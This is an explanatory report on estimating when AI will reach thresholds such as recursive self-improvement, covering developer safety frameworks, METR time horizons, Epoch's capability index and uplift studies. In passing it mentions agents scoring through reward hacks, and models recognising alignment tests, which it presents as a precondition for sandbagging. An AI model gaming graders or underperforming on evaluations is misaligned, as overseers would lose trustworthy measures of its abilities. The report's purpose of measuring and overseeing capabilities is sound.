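# Forecasting and nowcasting AI capabilities: why it is hard to say when a threshold such as recursive self-improvement will be reached

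## The two questions and the terms they need

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, or how likely it is to do so by a given date. Nowcasting means estimating what level AI has already reached and how fast it is improving. Companies and governments need both. Several AI developers have tied promises about security or halting work to thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or effect. Such a company can use a forecast to estimate how long it has to prepare, and a nowcast to judge whether the promise is already due.

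The facts needed for nowcasting already exist, which seems to make it easier than forecasting, but they are scattered. Developers test their strongest models in private, publish some measurements months late and keep others secret. In 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether AI had already crossed the threshold usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which AI improves AI and the improved AI then improves AI further.

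An error in the nowcast also causes an error in the forecast. If some capability doubles every six months, a forecaster who overestimates its present level by a factor of two will set the date for every later level six months too early.

### From weather and GDP to AI

The word nowcasting comes from meteorology. The World Meteorological Organization, in *AI-Powered Nowcasting is a game changer for weather prediction and early warnings* (2025), defines it as forecasting from minutes to hours ahead. Thunderstorms and heavy rain often develop too suddenly for ordinary short-range predictions, so forecasters use the latest radar and satellite data to project the storm a short way forward, and they find out the same day whether they were right.

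Economists borrowed the word "nowcasting" for estimating the current state of the economy. A central bank sets interest rates according to that state, but statisticians publish gross domestic product (GDP), or total output, only after the quarter has ended, and they revise the figure later. Meanwhile, other data arrive in no particular order. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007), which the *Journal of Monetary Economics* published in 2008, presents a formal way to use all of these data. It uses about 200 monthly US series, which agencies publish in 35 releases a month. A business survey covers the month in which it appears, while industrial production covers the month before, so the most recent rows of the data set have a "jagged edge" of filled and empty cells.

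The method has three steps. Because the 200 series tend to move together, a few common factors, F, can summarise them. The economists then look at past quarters for which GDP growth is known and fit an equation of the form

GDP growth = α + β × F

to find the coefficients α and β. Finally they estimate F for the current quarter from whatever data have arrived, and put it into the equation. The result is the expected value of GDP growth given the information available that day. With each new release they compute it again, and the expected error shrinks (leaving revisions aside). In this framework a nowcast is simply a forecast with a horizon of zero quarters.

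Much of this applies to AI. The data also have a jagged edge, because test scores often come out on the day a company releases a model, surveys of the company's programmers come out later, and figures on its training efficiency may never come out. Evaluators also revise old results when they find faults in a test. It makes sense to update an estimate with each release and to ask how much that release narrowed the uncertainty.

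Giannone and colleagues use past GDP to estimate the coefficients in their method and later GDP to check how good the nowcast was. No statistical office publishes a comparable quarterly figure for the level of AI capability or the speed of AI research. An analyst deciding how much weight to give a coding test against a staff survey therefore has no series of past outcomes to fit, and two analysts who disagree may never learn which of them was closer. A forecast of the top score on a named test by a named date is a partial exception, because it can be clearly checked. But such scores matter mostly as signs of something broader, and people must first agree on what that is.

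### Training, effective compute and two kinds of speed-up

Developers train a modern language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict what comes next. This produces a base model, and the pretraining loss measures the size of its prediction errors on unseen text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grading procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the successful patterns more likely. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics to a version of reinforcement learning that relies on automatically checkable answers. A nowcaster will miss such gains by tracking only pretraining loss, and may mistake them for progress on everything by tracking only coding and mathematics tests.

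Both stages consume compute, the arithmetic that chips perform. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the arithmetic, it has the same effect as three times as many chips. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, multiply three yearly growth rates: about 1.5 for the compute that a dollar buys, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase a year. The rate for algorithmic efficiency is the least certain, and they cite one estimate of 6, which would double the product. They leave open how much capability each further tenfold increase adds, allowing for anything between linear and exponential growth.

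Much confusion about AI research comes from mixing up two measures of speed. Uplift is how many times faster AI makes the work of researchers or programmers. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did at some earlier time, and it is usually much smaller than uplift.

Suppose, for example, that a team spends four weeks of every eight-week project writing code and four weeks waiting for experiments to run on its chips. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes five weeks, so the team finishes projects 1.6 times as fast. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency across the whole field speeds up by the same factor, so that it grows 5.8-fold a year (3 to the power 1.6) instead of threefold, while chips and investment grow as before. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, effective compute would then grow about 22-fold a year instead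 of 11-fold, which is 27% faster on a logarithmic scale. Real teams would rearrange their work to get more out of the AI, so the gap between the coding speedup and overall progress could be smaller, but treating "four times faster" as a measure of progress would still be a large overestimate.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The British mathematician Irving John Good described the idea of recursive self-improvement in 1965, before it had that name. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. According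 to Salvaggio, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term recursive self-improvement, along with the picture of a "seed AI" that sets off the explosion.

Good's machine is already superhuman when the loop begins, but people now often apply the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to much less capable systems. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some leading AI companies use it for any case in which AI helps improve models, while others reserve it for AI that does this work fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that a kind of RSI had been under way for years, because programmers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, was referring to the autonomous version and thought companies were getting close to it. Scribner (2026),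 in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines RSI as AI building better versions of itself without human guidance, and concluded in September 2026 that this had not yet happened.

Some positions fall in between. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI begins to build itself", 2026), describes a complete loop in which AI identifies a shortcoming, proposes an improvement and carries it out, the result is independently evaluated, and each round needs less human labour. By that standard, the public cases up to July 2026 were partial or "weak" RSI.

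To give a date, forecasters need an event they could recognise. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones defined by what a developer would choose. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading developer would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a developer would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

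Months or years could separate the two, because much of research lacks the checkable answers that much of programming has. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on questions from research papers that were not yet public, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. The experiment shows that AI can be good at coding without being equally good at research, but models have improved since, so it is a poor guide to how wide the gap is now.

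### The thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Developers define their own versions of the event in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its impact, compared with how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024, equals that of giving each of them a high-performing mid-career research engineer as an assistant. This is an uplift threshold, and OpenAI promises stricter security controls when a model reaches it.

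"Critical" is the level at which a model can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's model o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months. At this level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so these definitions may change.

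Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also distinguishes accelerating AI development from automating it. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" when developers have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates as a result. Google does not specify how much acceleration is substantial or which period sets the historical rate. A model reaches "automation level 1" when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A system that could do the work at ten times the team's cost would not qualify. Google recommends strong protection against model theft at the acceleration level and stronger protection at the automation level. Google may use records of its own progress, which outsiders cannot see, to judge whether a model has reached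 either level.

The table sets these events beside one another, with the work that people might still be doing on the day each one occurs.

| Event | What changes | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI help in building the next model | A single contribution is enough | Nearly everything |
| "High" | Uplift of researchers | Direct the research and do much of it |
| "Acceleration level 1", or "Critical" by the fivefold pace | Acceleration of progress | Any share of the work, if the pace is high enough |
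| Automated Coder | Replacement of programmers | Choose and interpret experiments |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, or "Critical" by the research agent | Quality of research | Set goals, supervise, allocate chips |
| "Automation level 1" | Replacement of any capabilities team at similar cost | Set goals and work outside those teams |
| A loop without humans | Autonomy | Nothing inside the loop |

Usage can shift even within one company. OpenAI said in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) that it wanted people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". Under the definition of "Critical", a loop with people in it would not be fully automated.

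### How the same facts give different dates

In September 2026 the developer Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Fortune reported that Anthropic meant Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. People who accept that figure can still disagree about whether RSI has begun. Those who count any AI feedback will say that it began years earlier, while those who have the closed loop in mind will say that it has not begun. Those who ask about acceleration cannot answer from this figure, because the share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster the models are improving.

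Defining a threshold with numbers helps only in part. Suppose everyone agrees that a company's pace of progress doubles every year from its 2024 level. The company reaches twice the 2024 pace after 12 months and five times the 2024 pace after about 28. If the threshold also requires the fivefold pace to last for six months, the date moves to about month 34. The choice of threshold alone can therefore move the date by nearly two years.

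*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that about three years' worth of progress could pile up before OpenAI's lagging indicator triggers a halt. It contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with the factor of two that Anthropic has used. The three-year figure is right if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the old pace produce 35 months of progress. But the critique overlooks OpenAI's leading indicator, which could trigger a halt sooner. It also points out that OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement". This is a serious gap, because if a company replaces rare large releases with frequent small ones, outsiders have to guess how many make a generation. The critique proposes halting when models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two months. An independent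 body could test for that more easily, but the test would show only when models reached a level of capability, and progress at that point could be fast or slow.

Analysts can also disagree about why progress sped up. A model reaches Google's acceleration level only if progress sped up because developers used AI. Two analysts might agree that progress has doubled in speed, but one might credit AI while the other credits larger purchases of chips. Only the first would say that a model had reached the threshold.

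The date given for a crossing also depends on the burden of proof. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Its tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but passing them does not prove that the model is above it. A company that follows this rule will announce a crossing as soon as its tests can no longer rule one out, while a scientist who waits for positive evidence will give a later date for the same model.

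## What benchmarks say about current systems

Most public estimates of AI capabilities start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Raw scores are hard to interpret, because a model that gets 70% on a hard test may be better than one that gets 90% on an easy test, and neither score shows how much of a researcher's work the model could do. Two organisations have tried to put scores on a more meaningful scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, converts them into the time a skilled human needs for the same task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one index. Both methods need tasks the best models sometimes fail, and by 2026 such tasks were running out.

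### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

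It then gives the tasks to an AI agent, which is a model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and see their output. The agent tries each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. Staff look for reward hacks, in which the agent gets its score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and correct the scores.

Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that links the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

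ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Each time the task gets twice as long, the left-hand side, known as the log-odds, falls by b.

Suppose that an agent has these success rates:

| Human time for the task | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
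|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

A curve with h = 4 hours and b = 0.7 fits them, so the 50% horizon is four hours. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which the curve reaches when the four-hour task length is halved twice, so the 80% horizon is one hour. A flatter curve with the same 50% horizon would have a much shorter 80% horizon.

The four hours in a four-hour horizon are how long the task takes people, not how long the agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed had never seen the project before, and METR compares them with new hires or freelancers, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can replace four hours of an experienced employee's work. The 50% success rate is partly an average over easy and hard tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5,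 for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How Epoch puts models and benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with a different problem. Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, and a test that was hard for the models of 2023 is useless for those of 2026. Epoch therefore borrows item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

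score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch then searches for the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the known scores.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1, with difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with a capability of 150 would score 73% on the first and 27% on the second. The index would therefore give the same rating to a model tested only on the first that scored 73% and a model tested only on the second that scored 27%. This comparison is possible because other models have taken both tests, and the difference in difficulty can be estimated from their scores.

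The scale has no natural zero or unit. When Epoch introduced the index in 2025, it gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. On a given benchmark, a ten-point gain always raises the log-odds by the same amount. On the easier test above, the first ten points lift a score from 50% to 73%, and the next ten lift it to 88%. Equal gains in points need not be equal gains in useful work. Anthropic has an internal version of the index, AECI.

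Under this formula, small changes in score have a large effect on the capability estimate when a test is saturated. On the easier test, going from 50% to 52% raises the estimate by less than one point, but going from 97% to 99% raises it by 11. A few wrong entries in the answer key could account for the difference between 97% and 99%. An index built on saturated tests would therefore change a lot on very little evidence, so Epoch has to keep adding harder tests.

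### Too few long tasks

Time horizons have the same problem. In January 2026 METR (2026) released an enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that took people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By February, according to METR's progress report (2026), models had nearly saturated the new suite as well. Longer tasks take a lot of specialist time to make. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, for example, would take 3,200 hours.

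METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, show how fragile the numbers had become. In February, METR reported a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) put it at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had corrected a mistake in its statistics on 3 March, while the model itself had not changed. *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR note by Alexander Barry (2026), traces the mistake to regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted coefficients small. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by about 17%.

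Too strong a penalty makes the curve too flat. Suppose, for example, that a model succeeds at 90% of half-hour tasks. Its time horizon, where the curve falls to 50%, is 14.7 hours with a steepness of 0.45 but 11.9 hours with a steepness of 0.48. For an older model that succeeds at 60% of half-hour tasks, the same change moves the horizon only from 56 minutes to 54. A slight error in the slope shifts the stronger model's horizon more because that horizon lies far beyond the tasks that determine most of the curve.

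The correction was small compared with the remaining uncertainty. Cotra, who works at METR, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and warned against taking the central figure literally, partly because, for long tasks, METR more often has only guesses of how long humans take. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, a gap of more than 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months. METR had put the model's 80% horizon at only about an hour, which implies that its success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer. When the decline is that slow, raising the success rate by five percentage points on tasks near the 50% horizon lengthens that horizon by almost half.

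In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model. METR estimated a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate was precise enough to show that the model was far ahead of those of 2025, but not to show how far ahead it was of Opus 4.6.

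Critics had found weaknesses in the suite while models were still well below its ceiling. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, pointed out that the range of task lengths that then mattered most contained only 14 tasks, so one extra success would raise the success rate in that range by seven percentage points. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning problems of the kind that developers train their models on. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* estimated that around a third of the tasks from HCAST, the main source of METR's longer tasks, had solutions in models' training data. A model that has memorised some solutions will score too high, and METR cannot simply subtract the effect because it differs from task to task.

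### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found fast progress in the abilities that AI research needs, but also growing difficulty in measuring them. The study added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR extended its scale to tasks this long with a new suite, in which most of the human times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, calculates that time horizons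 would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another. A 40-hour horizon could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

Models did less well on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers grade the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet they also graded the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These judgements are hard to reconcile unless a design can narrowly pass METR's bar without being one its staff would use. In another task, models rated philosophical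 arguments and did worse than people. Few open-ended tasks exist so far, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects that trends on them will remain difficult to establish. Such tasks matter a great deal for recursive self-improvement because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research.

### Money and skill in testing

A score also depends on how much the tester spends. Every run has a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and a higher limit may turn failures into successes. If a program can check the answer, a user can also pay for several attempts and keep one that passes. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham surveys ways to compare agents whose performance changes with spending.

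GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so repeated attempts could raise its overall success rate on tasks near its horizon from 50% to no more than about 67%. If it succeeds half the time at the third with mixed results, three attempts would raise the overall rate to about 63%, compared with 87.5% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance. A larger budget for each attempt, or a better scaffold, might still help with the tasks that it always failed.

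Testers also differ in how well they draw out what a model can do. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, picks one and fixes obvious problems before the real test. A developer that has worked with the model for months may know better settings, so an outside score can be too low. A score can also be too high if reviewers miss a reward hack. A newer worry is that models may recognise tests. In November 2026, METR researchers reported that recent models were increasingly able to tell 19 alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, from 36 capability evaluations. A model must be able to recognise a capability test before it can selectively do badly on it, but the result does not show that any model did so deliberately.

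### Tasks that a program cannot score

Most benchmarks contain only tasks that a program can score, but much real work can't be scored that way. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, asks agents to fix real problems in open-source software and runs tests on the result. METR showed some of the fixes that passed to the software's maintainers, who would have rejected about half. A fix can pass the tests and still be badly written or break something the tests do not cover. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and concluded that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. That model is long out of date, but the gap persists in newer ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November 2026. None met the standard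 Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap using data OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performed on their own employees' tasks. The 80% horizon on these tasks was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons Naam derived from the same models' ECI scores were roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

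The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR did not measure the longer horizons, which were converted from another scale. An employee who knows the project also needs less time than METR's contractors would, so the same task counts as shorter in company data. Some of the tasks that employees hand over may also be impossible, an objection that Naam himself discusses. If 15% are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. The agent in the worked example reaches 94% only on 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon would drop from an hour to 15 minutes. With a curve as flat as Opus 4.6's, the horizon would shrink by a factor of 14. These effects could explain much of a 33-fold difference. They do not explain why maintainers reject code that passes its tests, so some gap is real, though its size is very uncertain.

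### Models that outsiders have not tested

METR's chart covers only public models, and not all of those. One evaluation takes at least a week or two, and METR publishes the result only once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. In spring 2026, its page listed three recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, without time horizons. The highest published figure is therefore a lower limit on the time horizon of developers' best models, even if the measurement is perfect.

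Evaluators sometimes get access to a model before release, but only briefly. In its summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) reports having 10 business days and using five tasks. One was a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget. In a later summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on the training contest and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. It made these observations by 23 September, using an early snapshot of the model, and published them on 9 November.

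If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 35% in those 47 days. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one, its horizon would be about three times as long. Nobody outside the company knows the true lead, and it can change because the company can decide to hold a model back. Giving an evaluator deeper access helps the evaluator more than the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic showed METR much more internal information, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

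### Whether the trend can be right when the level is wrong

Defenders of these measures argue that many of the errors hardly affect the measured rate of progress. If METR's human times were all double what they should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the time horizons take to double would stay the same. ErnestScribbler tested this by varying how the human times enter the calculation. METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and counting them raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

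The argument holds only if the error is about equally large for old and new models. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could break this condition and cannot be tested with the public data. If those people were twice as fast as the ones who timed the short tasks, the trend would be missing one doubling. METR's figures show seven and a half doublings between GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, and Opus 4.6, with 12 hours. With one more, the true doubling time would be about 12% shorter than METR's figures imply, a modest error.

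Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a different problem, which is that multiplying human time by the same factor does not always raise the difficulty for AI by the same amount. He re-estimated the time horizons of 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty changes with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 with a much smaller improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of GPT-4's successors passed through this easier range, so part of the speed-up on METR's chart after 2023 may come from the choice of tasks.

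The ECI offers a partial check, because it does not depend on how long tasks take humans. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), another forum post, reports that progress on the index also roughly doubled in speed in early 2024. This makes it less likely that METR's timings produced the whole speed-up. But both measures depend heavily on tasks with checkable answers, which are the tasks where reinforcement learning improves models most. A shift in training towards such tasks would make both measures rise faster, even if other abilities improved more slowly.

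For open-ended work, then, the defence requires the proportional gap between tests and real tasks to stay about the same. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because from June to October 2026 the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This evidence covers only four months at one company. As models improve, employees may also give them messier tasks of the same length, which would hold down the measured horizon.

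## How much AI speeds up research: trials, surveys and output records

Uplift is how much more people get done with AI, which benchmarks don't capture because they test what a model can do by itself. Researchers have tried to measure it by timing people with and without AI, surveying a company's staff, and counting what they produce. The results from late 2025 and 2026 range from 1.04x in a trial to 8x in a count of code. The studies covered different people and models, but much of the gap is because they measured different quantities.

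### Timing people with and without AI

METR ran the best-known trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they meant to do on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers recorded how long each task took. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard, so AI should account for any large difference in average time.

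The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. METR (2025) described the slowdown as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and the result is not a guide to current models. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimate and the measured effect is still a reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much AI speeds up their work.

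METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In the results, published in February 2026 (METR, 2026), AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, or uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks these figures are too low, because by then many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

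Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 10 hours each without AI and 9.5 hours with it, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. If she avoids submitting those two, the trial will measure an uplift of 1.05x. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total time from 120 hours to 80, an uplift of 1.5x.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for this pattern in METR's data. The speed-up was 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That fits METR's explanation, but the difference is modest, and nobody can tell from the submitted tasks how extreme the missing ones were.

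The trial had other faults. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the measured average time without AI is too short. Other developers worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long a single task had taken. METR concluded that developers probably were faster by early 2026, but that its data gave only very weak evidence of how much faster.

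METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had access to AI and worked on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

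The 1.8x is Fable 5's uplift over Opus 4.6. To get Fable 5's uplift over no AI, METR would have to multiply 1.8 by Opus 4.6's uplift over no AI on the same task, which the pilot did not measure. The task also suits AI unusually well, so the 1.8x may not carry over to research whose results are harder to score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar exercise in which a model speeds up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, while Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

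### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap, and a company can ask its staff about models that outsiders have never used. In September 2025, the median respondent at Anthropic estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a 1.25x uplift. For Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the median was 2x and the mean was over 3x, according to a forum post by wunan. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams about Mythos Preview, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as they would without any AI.

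The September respondents were among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the March group was broader. Heavy users tend to report more uplift than their colleagues, so the broader sample in March should, if anything, have lowered the figure and does not explain the rise.

METR (2026) concluded that the survey results in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report were little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's objections included the sample size, the granularity and framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. The surveys on Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each.

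From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3x for speed, but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording. The two can differ because a researcher might, for example, use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but hardly matters to the project. Anthropic's March poll asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of these low-value tasks, but METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now.

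Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people answered 10x or higher on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported less uplift than any other group. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

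In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt discusses what Anthropic's figure would mean if it were literally true. A respondent who answers "4x" could mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, which Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration. They could also mean that AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees, which is less valuable, or that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

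Greenblatt's own rough guess for serial labour acceleration was 1.55x. If he believed the figure was 4x, he would expect an Automated Coder in about 1.3 years instead of four, so he wanted Anthropic to say exactly what it had asked and how much it trusted the answers. Anthropic has since published more about the method and says the true uplift in March was probably somewhat below 4x, though it finds the overall claim plausible.

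The AI Futures Project agrees that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that the trend can still be informative. It tracks the gain, which is uplift minus one. The reported gain rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, or about three and a half doublings. If staff exaggerated the gain by the same factor both times, the true gain doubled the same number of times.

But the exaggeration may have grown. As models improve, people can give them more low-value work, which widens the gap between the speed-up people notice and the value added. If 1.25x was right in September and Greenblatt's 1.55x was right in the spring, the gain only slightly more than doubled. METR's respondents put their uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, so the gain doubled less than twice in a year, although respondents may misremember the earlier period. All these figures suggest that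 uplift is rising, but at widely different rates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, extrapolate self-reported uplift as one of several forecasting methods and warn that the reports may overstate it.

### Counting code

Companies can also measure what their staff produce. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

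The two figures also seem inconsistent. If output rose eightfold and a fifth of it did not come from Claude, that fifth would be 1.6 times everything engineers used to merge, but engineers are unlikely to be typing more than before. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes files that other software generated, and that its records miss some of Claude's work.

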